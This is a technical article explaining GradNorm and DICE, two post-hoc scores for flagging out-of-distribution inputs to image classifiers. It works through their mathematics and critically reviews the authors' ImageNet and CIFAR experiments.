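# GradNorm and DICE: Two Scores from Sharon Yixuan Li's Group for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs

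## Detecting inputs a classifier was not trained on

GradNorm and DICE let a trained image classifier flag inputs unlike anything in its training data. Both come from the group of Sharon Yixuan Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. GradNorm scores an input by the size of a gradient at the classifier's last layer. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced it in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. DICE, or "directed sparsification", sets most of the last layer's weights to zero and then computes an older score using the remaining weights. Sun and Li (2021) proposed it in *DICE* and presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision the following year.

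GradNorm and DICE address a problem that arises because a classifier assigns every input to a class on a fixed list. A network trained on animal species, for example, labels a photograph of a car as a species. The car is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it belongs to none of the training classes, while pictures of the listed animals are in-distribution (ID). The definition depends on the class, not the picture's appearance. A blurred photograph of a dog remains ID for a classifier that has a dog class, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a public benchmark of OOD detectors. Huang and colleagues likewise limit GradNorm to detecting inputs for which the classifier should make no prediction.

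A wrong answer about the car would do less harm if it came with low confidence, meaning a low probability for the winning class, but the confidence is often high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. In practice, a diagnostic system might encounter a disease missing from its training data, or a driving system might encounter an unfamiliar object on the road. Both examples come from Sun (2023), *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, the doctoral thesis that DICE's first author wrote under Li.

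### From features to probabilities

Both methods act on the very end of the network, so it helps to follow the last steps in detail. The earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of m numbers called features, written h, which are the activations of the layer just before the last. The last layer holds one weight for every pairing of a feature with a class, plus a constant (the bias) for each class. To score class c, the layer multiplies each feature by its weight for c and adds up the products:

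f_c = w_1c·h_1 + w_2c·h_2 + … + w_mc·h_m + b_c

The result f_c is the logit of class c, and each product w_ic·h_i is the contribution of feature i to class c. ResNet-50, the network in DICE's largest experiment, has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so this layer has just over two million weights.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

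p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C))

Here C is the number of classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest logit is only three more than the second, but its probability is about 20 times as large. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this fast growth of the exponential as a reason high confidence is so common. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of 15, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1.

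The gradient of a quantity that depends on a network's weights is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the quantity changes as that weight changes and the others stay fixed. Training consists largely of computing the gradient of an error measure and shifting the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. GradNorm uses only the gradient's overall size and leaves the weights unchanged.

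GradNorm takes the gradient of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions u and p, it is the sum over classes c of u_c·log(u_c/p_c), which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Here u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and p is the softmax output. For the three probabilities above, the divergence is about 1.30 (with natural logarithms). Huang and colleagues expected ID images to give larger values because the predicted probabilities for such images tend to be concentrated on one class.

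### Scores and thresholds

GradNorm and DICE are post-hoc detectors, which use an already trained network to compute a score S(x) for an input x. The detector accepts x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and otherwise flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD). Setting λ requires only ID images, and it is usually chosen so that 95% of them score at least λ.

The alternative is to train the network differently, for example by showing it outliers and penalising confident answers on them. Sun's thesis gives two objections to this. Most such methods need outlier images, and retraining a large model can take a prohibitive amount of compute. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) also point out in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that nobody can collect everything a classifier might encounter.

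A post-hoc detector also doesn't change the classifier's labels. DICE alters the last layer only to compute the score. The original last layer still labels each image that passes the threshold, so Sun and Li can promise the same classification accuracy. But that promise covers only the labels, and a system that refuses every flagged input will still turn away one in twenty ID images at the usual threshold, including many that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

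### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test has 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, and the tester sets the threshold so that 950 of the ID images pass. If 300 of the OOD images also pass, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better, and a detector that scored images at random would get 95%.

FPR95 describes a single threshold, while the other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers all thresholds. AUROC is the percentage of all possible pairs of one ID image and one OOD image in which the ID image has the higher score. If the ID image scores higher in 900,000 of a million pairs, the AUROC is 90%. Chance gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

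A detector can do well on AUROC but badly on FPR95. Suppose it scores 900 of 1,000 ID images above every OOD image and the other 100 below every OOD image. Its AUROC is 90%, but accepting 950 ID images requires a threshold below the scores of all the OOD images, so its FPR95 is 100%. This case is extreme, but it shows that FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, which is why papers report both measures.

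Both Li-group papers count ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as ID. OpenOOD, by Zhang and colleagues including Li and Sun, counts OOD as positive. Its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images, and its FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged by mistake. For the imaginary detector just described, that share is 10%, since only the 100 low-scoring ID images fall below the threshold, whereas the Li-group papers' convention gives an FPR95 of 100%. FPR95 values from OpenOOD therefore shouldn't be compared with those from the GradNorm or DICE paper. AUROC is the same under both conventions because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

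Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. If 100 of 100,000 images are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30%, as the two papers define it, will flag 70 OOD images and 4,995 ID images, so nearly all its alarms will be false.

### The detectors used for comparison

Five earlier post-hoc detectors recur in the comparisons, and Li is a co-author of three of them: ODIN, the energy score and ReAct.

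The oldest and simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline after finding that it tends to be lower for OOD images than for correctly classified ID ones. Detection depends only on how the scores rank, so MSP can be useful even though it is a misleading measure of confidence.

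ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, starts from the same score but divides all the logits by a constant called the temperature, often 1,000, before applying softmax. It also shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the winning probability. The shift tends to affect ID images more, which widens the gap between their scores and those of OOD images. ODIN therefore used gradients before GradNorm did, but it took them with respect to the pixels and still computed the score from the softmax output. The ImageNet experiments in the GradNorm and DICE papers both omit ODIN's pixel shift because it did not help there.

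The Mahalanobis detector uses a classifier's features instead of its softmax output. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the training features of each class, with the same shape for every class. An input's score falls as its features get farther from the nearest class centre, with distance measured relative to the distribution's spread in each direction.

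The energy score matters most for what follows, because DICE uses it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits:

S(x) = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C))

Liu and colleagues define energy as the negative of S(x), then flip the sign so that ID images score higher. Unlike softmax probabilities, the score depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a score of about 5.07, while 15, 12 and 11 give about 15.07. The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus S(x). Both terms tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the difference between ID and OOD images. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and frog. A picture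 of a house number got a softmax confidence of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image, while their energy scores were 7.11 and 11.19.

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps every feature at a fixed ceiling before computing the energy score, because OOD images often produce unusually large values in a few features. By default, the ceiling is the level below which 90% of ID activations lie. Sun's thesis describes DICE as the follow-up to this work, moving from the activations to the weights that multiply them. The DICE paper compares DICE with ReAct and also tests the two together. The GradNorm paper compares its method with the other four methods.

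### The ImageNet and CIFAR tests

For years researchers tested OOD detectors mostly on small pictures with few classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, argued that success there would not carry over to larger problems, and showed that the FPR95 of the MSP baseline rose from about 17% to 77% as the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000. They built a larger test around ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and both GradNorm and DICE use it for their main results. ImageNet supplies the ID images. The OOD images come from four other collections:

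| OOD set | Contents | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Plants | 110 | 10,000 |
| SUN | Nature-related scenes, such as forests and icebergs | 50 | 10,000 |
| Places | Scenes | 50 | 10,000 |
| Textures | Close-up patterns | 47 | 5,640 |

Huang and Li picked the iNaturalist, SUN and Places classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, and used all of Textures. The main result in both later papers is the unweighted average over the four sets, so Textures counts as much as each of the others despite having little more than half as many images. SUN and Places both consist of scene images, so half of the average depends on how well a detector handles scenes. Harder sets are available. OpenOOD includes iNaturalist and Textures but classes them as far-OOD, meaning easy for detectors to tell from the ID data, and adds other, harder sets as near-OOD.

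The smaller tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 network on each and drew OOD images from four sources: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Places365, Textures and a cropped version of LSUN, a collection of scenes. Sun and Li trained DenseNet-101 instead and added two more scene datasets, iSUN and a resized version of LSUN.

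The two papers also use different networks in their ImageNet tests. GradNorm's main results come from a ResNetv2-101 given 480×480-pixel images, while DICE's come from a ResNet-50 given 224×224-pixel images. This matters when comparing their results, because the plain energy score's FPR95, averaged over the same four OOD sets, differs by more than twelve percentage points between the papers.

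## How the two scores are computed and what their mathematics shows

### GradNorm as a product of two factors

GradNorm begins with the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the softmax output. Every uniform probability is 1/C, so the divergence D works out to

D = −(log p_1 + … + log p_C)/C − log C

The logarithm of p_c equals the logit f_c minus the energy score. Substituting this gives

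D = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C)) − (f_1 + … + f_C)/C − log C

The divergence is therefore the energy score minus the average logit, minus a constant. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, that is 5.07 − 2.67 − 1.10 = 1.30, as before.

The next step is to find how D responds to a single weight w_ic, which links feature i to class c. This weight affects D only through the logit f_c, so its slope is the product of two simpler slopes. Raising f_c raises the energy score at the rate p_c and the average logit at the rate 1/C, so D rises at the rate p_c − 1/C. Raising w_ic raises f_c at the rate h_i. Together they give

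∂D/∂w_ic = h_i·(p_c − 1/C)

GradNorm takes the L1 norm of this gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of all m × C slopes. Each slope is a number that depends only on the feature times a number that depends only on the class, so the sum splits into a product:

S(x) = (|h_1| + … + |h_m|) × (|p_1 − 1/C| + … + |p_C − 1/C|)

The first bracket, the feature factor, is the L1 norm of h and measures the total size of the features. The second, the probability factor, measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Half of it is a standard quantity called the total variation distance, as Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*

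Huang and colleagues derive this factorisation themselves, in a version that includes a temperature, which they set to 1 by default. They conclude that GradNorm combines information from the features and the output. The formula also supports a stronger conclusion: at the last layer, the gradient norm depends only on the size of h and the spread of p. The classifier already computes h and p when it labels an image, so GradNorm doesn't need backpropagation, the backward pass normally used to compute gradients. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two sums with a total of 3,048 terms replace a sum over about two million slopes.

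The factorisation does not require the L1 norm. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, also factors into the L2 norm of h times the L2 norm of the differences p_c − 1/C. Huang and colleagues prefer L1 because higher-order norms give extra weight to the largest slopes.

The pytorch-ood library provides GradNorm under the name *GradNormKL* and uses "GradNorm" for a different detector that needs labelled OOD data. The library also reverses the sign of the score, so higher scores mean OOD.

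### Three invented inputs

The table applies the formula to a classifier with two features and three classes.

| Input | h | p | Feature factor | Probability factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 4 | 1.13 | 4.53 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.70 |

Suppose A is an ID image, B is an OOD image with a low-confidence prediction, and C is an OOD image with a high-confidence prediction. MSP cannot separate A from C, since both get 0.90. GradNorm can, because C has smaller features. But this works only if OOD images have smaller features than ID images. An OOD image with the same probabilities but features of (4, 1) would score 5.67, higher than A.

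### The ceiling on the probability factor

The probabilities sum to one, as do C copies of 1/C, so the total excess above 1/C equals the total shortfall below it. The probability factor is therefore twice the total shortfall. No probability can fall short by more than 1/C, and at least one does not fall short, so the factor is at most 2(C−1)/C. It reaches this maximum, which is 1.33 for three classes and 1.998 for 1,000, when one class has all the probability.

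Unlike the probability factor, the KL divergence and the feature factor have no upper limit. Doubling the logits 5, 2 and 1 to 10, 4 and 2 raises the divergence from 1.30 to 3.57 but the probability factor only from 1.21 to 1.33. The probability factor is therefore almost constant among near-certain predictions, and GradNorm ranks those inputs almost entirely by feature size.

With many classes, even an uncertain prediction can have a probability factor near the maximum. In a 1,000-class model, an even split between two classes gives a factor of 1.996, and an even split among ten gives 1.98. The MSP scores for these predictions are 0.5 and 0.1. The probability factor mainly reflects whether a prediction gives most classes almost no probability, so feature size can decide the ranking even among quite uncertain predictions.

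Changing the temperature alters this balance. A very low temperature pushes the probability factor close to its maximum for nearly every input, so only feature size distinguishes them. A high temperature flattens every prediction, and Huang and colleagues argue that this makes ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart because the probability factor approaches zero. That can't be the whole explanation, since shrinking all scores by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. At high temperatures, the probability factor becomes roughly proportional to the average distance of the logits from their mean, so the score still contains information, though of a different kind.

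The idea that ID images have larger features is an empirical assumption that does not follow from the algebra. The unusually large OOD activations that motivated ReAct complicate this assumption, since they would raise the feature factor.

### Why the target is uniform

Huang and colleagues measure the prediction against a uniform distribution because a new input has no true label and because a uniform target uses the probabilities of all the classes. On the second point, they show that GradNorm's gradient is the average of C ordinary training gradients, one for each class. The gradient for class c is that of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, with c treated as the correct answer.

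The predicted class can serve as the target in place of the missing true label. The feature factor then stays the same, but the second factor becomes 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the highest probability. Inputs A, B and C score 0.80, 2.00 and 0.30. Confidence now lowers the score while large features raise it, so an ID image with both gets opposing effects, whereas with a uniform target both raise the score. When Huang and colleagues tried the predicted class as the target, ID images had smaller gradients than OOD images, the reverse of the pattern with a uniform target. They expected this reversal because training explicitly reduces the cross-entropy loss on ID data, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

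The probability factor sums over all the classes, but it depends only on the largest probability, p_max, when no other class has a probability above 1/C. It then equals 2(p_max − 1/C), which ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. More than one class can easily exceed 1/C when there are 1,000 classes and 1/C is 0.001, but this is less common with ten.

### Other uses of gradients

ODIN also depends on the L1 norm of a gradient, though less directly. Liang and colleagues showed that shifting every pixel by a small amount ε raises the log of the winning probability by about ε times the L1 norm of its gradient with respect to the pixels. They found that this norm tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images, which were ID for their network, than for most OOD images. GradNorm's gradient norm also tends to be larger for ID inputs, but ODIN uses its gradient only to shift the pixels, so it needs a backward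 pass through the whole network and then a second forward pass.

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected OOD inputs to give larger gradients. They reasoned that the size of the gradient during training indicates how much the network has to change. Suppose a trained network has to fit an input to an unfamiliar label. If the input is familiar, the network only needs to connect features it already has to the label, whereas an unfamiliar input also requires new features, which should take a larger change. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Lee and AlRegib found much smaller gradients for digits than for four sets of colour photographs. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, expect the same. They imagine a network trained only on the digits 0 and 6, which has learned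 curves but no straight lines and so cannot properly represent a 1.

These findings are compatible with GradNorm's because the two methods measure different things. Igoe and colleagues describe both as using a uniform target with the same loss, but Lee and AlRegib use a label of all ones, as if the input belonged to every class at once, and compare it with the output one class at a time using binary cross-entropy. At the last layer, this loss has a large slope for every class that the network rejects. A confidently classified ID image has many such classes, but an OOD image may too, so a more concentrated prediction does not raise the gradient as reliably as it does in GradNorm. Lee and AlRegib also use squared L2 norms from every layer, whereas the factorisation above covers only the last.

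They then feed these norms to a small classifier trained on both ID and OOD examples. The classifier can use a difference in either direction, so its accuracy doesn't show that OOD gradients are larger. The digit experiment is direct evidence that they are, but digits and colour photographs are very easy to tell apart. Huang and colleagues add that a classifier trained on the OOD datasets used for testing can overfit to them, whereas GradNorm needs no OOD data and no second classifier.

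### How DICE chooses its weights

DICE keeps the features as they are and removes some of their connections to the classes. For every weight, Sun and Li average the contribution w_ic·h_i over the training data. The weight is the same for every image, so this average is simply the weight times the feature's mean activation:

v_ic = w_ic × (mean of h_i over the training images)

The pytorch-ood implementation in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.dice* computes it this way. DICE therefore takes only one mean per feature from the training set, or 2,048 numbers for ResNet-50, and doesn't use the class labels. As a result, a feature specific to a single class can rank low. If a feature averages 5 on the images of one class in 1,000 and zero on all the others, its overall mean is only 0.005. Even with a weight of 2, its average contribution is 0.01, less than the 0.05 from a general-purpose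 feature with a mean of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1.

DICE next ranks all m × C average contributions together, keeps the weights with the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity is the fraction removed, 1 − k/(m·C). Sun and Li chose it from six values between 0.1 and 0.99, using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD inputs. They settled on 0.9 for the CIFAR networks and 0.7 for ImageNet, where DICE keeps about 614,000 of roughly two million weights. It then recomputes each logit from the remaining weights and the unchanged bias:

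f_c(DICE) = (sum of w_ic·h_i over the weights kept for class c) + b_c

The final score is the energy score of these new logits. DICE keeps the same weights for every image, so it does not rank them again for each new input.

Because DICE ranks the whole matrix at once, some classes can keep many more weights than others. Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements*, point out that a class can even lose all its weights. Its logit would then equal its bias for every image. Their variant, DICE-COL, avoids this by removing the same percentage of weights from each class.

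### One class worked through

The next example has four features, one class and no bias, so the energy score equals the logit. DICE keeps two of the four weights.

| Feature | Weight | Mean ID activation | Average contribution | Kept | Contribution, ID input | Contribution, OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | No | −1 | 0 |
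| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No | 0 | 4 |

The ID input has activations of (3, 1, 1, 0) and the OOD input has (0.5, 0.5, 0, 8). With all the weights, they score 6 and 5.5. With only the first two weights, they score 7 and 1.5. Most of the improvement comes from dropping feature 4, which is usually near zero on ID data but very active for this OOD input. GradNorm's feature factor would rank these two inputs in the wrong order, since the activations sum to 5 for the ID input and 9 for the OOD input.

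The ID score rises because DICE has removed a negative contribution. More generally, DICE ranks weights by their average contribution and removes the lowest first, so it starts with those whose average contributions are negative. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-101 produce features that are never negative, so each average contribution either has the same sign as its weight or is zero. As long as DICE removes only weights with negative average contributions, no logit can fall for any input. Once it has removed them all, every remaining contribution is zero or positive, so no feature can count against a class.

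Sun and Li argue that negative weights can add noise to the output. They compare DICE with ordinary pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero and so can keep large negative ones. Part of DICE's effect could therefore come from discarding negative weights, regardless of how it ranks the positive ones.

### The variance lemma

Sun and Li's mathematical explanation concerns variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. For one class, they treat the contribution of each feature on OOD inputs as a random variable with variance σ_i². They order the features by average contribution on ID data and drop the lowest t. If the contributions are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so dropping t of them reduces the variance of the logit by

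σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_t²

This is the whole lemma. Sun and Li argue that a narrower spread of OOD outputs makes them easier to separate from ID outputs.

Features in a real network can vary together, so Sun and Li extend the result to correlated contributions. The reduction in variance then also includes twice the covariance of every pair in which DICE drops at least one member. Covariance is positive when two contributions tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Negative covariances can outweigh the variances, in which case dropping contributions increases the variance. For example, if two varying contributions always cancel exactly, their sum has no variance, but dropping one leaves the variance of the other.

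When the features are correlated, whether variance falls therefore has to be measured. For a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs, Sun and Li found that most covariances were close to zero. Many small covariances can still add up across the 58,311 pairs that 342 features form, but Sun and Li also calculated the totals. The variances of the dropped features plus twice the covariances of all the pairs come to 6.8, and twice the covariances among the kept features comes to 2.2. The variance falls by the difference, 4.6, although this is for one network and one OOD set.

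Even where variance does fall, the lemma cannot show that DICE's choice of weights separates ID from OOD, because the proof does not use the ranking by ID contribution. Under independence, dropping any set of features lowers the variance or leaves it unchanged, so the same proof would support dropping features at random or dropping the ones DICE keeps. Dropping all of them would reduce the variance to zero and make detection impossible.

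Separation depends on the distance between ID and OOD scores relative to their spread, so lower variance doesn't by itself mean better separation. Halving every weight in the one-class example would cut the variance of the score to a quarter without changing how the inputs rank. Sun and Li note that DICE reduces the variance of ID outputs too, so they supplement the lemma with measurements of the gap between the mean ID and OOD outputs.

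DICE's choice of weights can make detection worse for some inputs. Suppose another OOD input in the one-class example has activations of (4, 0.5, 3, 0). It scores 5.5 with all the weights, just below the ID input's 6, but 8.5 with the two that DICE keeps, above the ID input's 7. This input strongly activates a feature that matters for ID data, and DICE has removed the negative weight that lowered its score. DICE helps when OOD inputs mainly activate features that contribute little on ID data, and only experiments can show how often they do.

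Sun and Li write that variance reduction "provably explains" DICE's effectiveness. The matching sentence in Sun's thesis has "probably explains" instead. The change may be a slip, but "probably" fits the mathematics better.

Lower variance could help directly by reducing OOD scores more than ID scores. The energy score is close to the largest logit, and the largest of many noisy values tends to be high because there are many of them. If an OOD input's 1,000 logits varied independently around the same mean, following a bell curve with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1, the largest would average about 3.2 above that mean. Halving the standard deviation would reduce this to about 1.6, lowering the typical OOD score. An ID image's score should fall less, because its largest logit usually comes from strong evidence for one class. This argument goes beyond the lemma, however,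 and real logits are not independent, since all the classes use the same features.

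## What the authors' own experiments found

Both papers report large improvements over the energy score on ImageNet. GradNorm lowered the average FPR95 from 71.03% to 54.70%, and DICE, on a different network, lowered it from 58.41% to 34.75%. These results date from 2021 and 2022, and later benchmarks, including that of Zhang and colleagues, rank the methods differently. The papers also include ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, which test the authors' explanations of why their methods work.

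### GradNorm against earlier detectors

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on a ResNetv2-101 from BiT, a family of image models released by Google. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The KL Matching row comes from the earlier paper by Huang and Li, which used the same network and test sets.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
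| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| KL Matching | 27.36 | 67.52 | 72.61 | 49.70 | 54.30 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |

GradNorm did better than the energy score on all four out-of-distribution datasets, with an average AUROC of 86.31% versus 82.74%. It did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on Textures, the only dataset where that detector did well.

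Huang and colleagues describe the gain of 16.33 points as an improvement on the previous best method, but their table omits KL Matching. This detector compares an image's softmax probabilities with a typical set of probabilities for each class. Its average FPR95 was slightly better than GradNorm's, but its AUROC was worse, at 83.82%. It is also slower than GradNorm when there are many classes. Huang and Li needed 20.6 minutes to score 60,000 images with KL Matching, compared with 3.1 minutes with the energy score.

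On a second ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for the energy score. Their average AUROCs were much closer, at 88.07% and 87.30%, and the energy score had the higher AUROC on Places. GradNorm's benefit on this network was mostly at the 95% threshold rather than in the overall ranking of images.

The CIFAR tests, on a ResNet-20, gave a similar average improvement with one clear exception. For CIFAR-10, GradNorm averaged 28.39%, while Mahalanobis, the best of the other detectors, averaged 37.16%. For CIFAR-100, GradNorm averaged 56.10% and the energy score 70.57%. But GradNorm did worse than both the energy score and ODIN when the OOD images came from Places365:

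| ID data | MSP | ODIN | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.05 | 45.86 | 46.48 | 57.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.57 | 82.57 | 82.55 | 88.74 |

On Places365, GradNorm had a lower AUROC than even MSP for both networks. This is hard to see in the averages because GradNorm was nearly perfect on the cropped LSUN images, with an FPR95 of 0.23% for CIFAR-10 and 1.12% for CIFAR-100. Both datasets consist of scenes, so subject matter can't explain the difference.

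### Which parts of GradNorm matter

GradNorm's score is the product of a feature factor and a probability factor, and Huang and colleagues tested each on its own. On the ResNetv2-101, the feature factor alone had an average FPR95 of 71.00% and the probability factor alone 73.18%, compared with 54.70% for their product. This is good evidence for their claim that the two factors carry different information. The feature factor's AUROC was 74.65%, so the ID image had the larger total activation in about three out of four pairs of one ID and one OOD image. This supports the assumption that ID images have larger features, at least on this network.

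The temperature results also fit the formula. At a temperature of 0.0625, where only feature size should still matter, the FPR95 was 70.95%, almost the same as for the feature factor alone. The default temperature of 1 gave the best average, but a temperature of 2 was within half a point of it, at 55.19%. The temperature of 2 did better on SUN and Places and worse on iNaturalist and Textures, so the best temperature depends on the OOD images.

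Huang and colleagues present GradNorm as evidence that gradients hold useful information that earlier detectors ignored, but their test of different layers gives no reason to think that backpropagation finds anything the forward pass has missed. GradNorm worked best at the last layer, where its gradient norm depends only on the features and the softmax probabilities, both of which the forward pass computes. Using the gradient of every weight raised the average FPR95 to 69.35%, and using only the network's first block of layers gave 73.52%. The earlier layers may still hold useful information, since summing over all layers lets those with the most weights or the largest gradients dominate the total.

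The choice of norm mattered even more. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm raised the average FPR95 from 54.70% to 76.83%. The L2 norm gives extra weight to large slopes, which can hurt detection through the probability factor. Suppose a 1,000-class model changes from certainty about one class to an even split between two. The probability factor falls by about 0.1% with the L1 norm, but by 29% with the L2 norm. The L2 score therefore penalises an ID image heavily when the classifier is split between two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. MSP does the same, which may be why its average FPR95 of 76.96% is so close.

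The L1 norm was not the best on every dataset. Using an exponent of 0.8 instead raised the average FPR95 by only about a point, to 55.80%, but it lowered the FPR95 on Textures from 61.42% to 33.40% and raised it on iNaturalist from 50.03% to 66.25%. Huang and colleagues ran these ablations on the same four OOD sets as the main comparison. The last layer, the L1 norm and a temperature of 1 each gave the lowest average on those sets, so the headline result may be somewhat optimistic for other kinds of OOD images, even though GradNorm has no settings left to tune.

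GradNorm also did worse on wider networks. Tripling the width of the 101-layer BiT model raised the average FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%, and tripling the width of the 50-layer model raised it from 56.91% to 61.74%. Huang and colleagues conclude that too many parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to tell apart. But Huang and Li had tested the same five models with MSP and with their own detector, and found that detection generally improved as the models grew, so the problem is specific to GradNorm. Replacing a classifier with a larger, more accurate one could make GradNorm worse at detecting OOD images.

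### DICE against earlier detectors

Sun and Li tested DICE with a DenseNet-101 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95 (in per cent) over six OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.73 | 80.13 | 66.95 |
| ODIN | 24.57 | 58.14 | 56.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 31.42 | 55.37 | 87.43 |
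| Energy | 26.55 | 68.45 | 58.41 |
| ReAct | 26.45 | 62.27 | 31.43 |
| DICE | 20.83 | 49.72 | 34.75 |

DICE uses the energy score, so the fairest comparison is with the energy score computed using all the weights. Dropping weights lowered the FPR95 by 5.72 points on CIFAR-10, 18.73 on CIFAR-100 and 23.66 on ImageNet. DICE had the lowest average FPR95 on both CIFAR datasets, but ReAct, from Sun and colleagues, did better on ImageNet.

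ReAct changes the features and DICE changes the weights, so a detector can use both. The combination reached 27.25% on ImageNet, the best result in the DICE paper. Sun and Li report a 5.78-point improvement over ReAct alone in their text, but the figures in their table give 4.18. Even the smaller gain suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors. But it is much less than DICE's gain over the plain energy score, so ReAct also corrects much of what DICE corrects on ImageNet.

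Like GradNorm, DICE did poorly on Places365 in the CIFAR tests. For CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 48.59%, compared with 39.40% for the energy score with no weights dropped. For CIFAR-100, the two were almost equal, at 79.58% and 79.20%. DICE can be expected to fail this way when OOD images activate the same features as ID images.

Sun and Li also applied DICE to MSP on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the average FPR95 from 48.73% to 43.67%. DICE improved the energy score by a similar amount, but reached a much lower FPR95 of 20.83%. These results suggest that dropping weights helps more than one score, and that the choice of score matters at least as much as dropping weights.

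### Does lower variance explain DICE?

Sun and Li's variance lemma holds for any choice of weights, so if lower variance were enough to improve detection, dropping weights at random should help too. To test this, Sun and Li compared DICE with random dropping and with ordinary pruning, which removes the smallest weights. All three methods dropped the same share of weights, 90% for CIFAR and 70% for ImageNet, and used the energy score. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent.

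| ID data | No weights dropped | Random weights | Smallest weights | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.55 | 62.12 | 24.25 | 20.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.45 | 77.48 | 59.93 | 49.72 |
| ImageNet | 58.41 | 76.28 | 52.81 | 34.75 |

Randomly dropping contributions made detection worse on all three datasets. If contributions were independent, dropping 70% of them at random would remove about 70% of a logit's variance on average, yet the FPR95 on ImageNet rose by almost 18 points, probably because random dropping also discards most of the evidence that an ID image belongs to its class. Lower variance is therefore not enough to improve detection. It could still help when the detector keeps that evidence, as DICE's ranking tries to do, but then the ranking must be part of the explanation for why DICE works.

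Ordinary pruning helped on all three datasets, but on ImageNet its improvement was less than a quarter of DICE's. Unlike DICE, it ignores how active each feature is and keeps large negative weights. Either difference could explain DICE's advantage.

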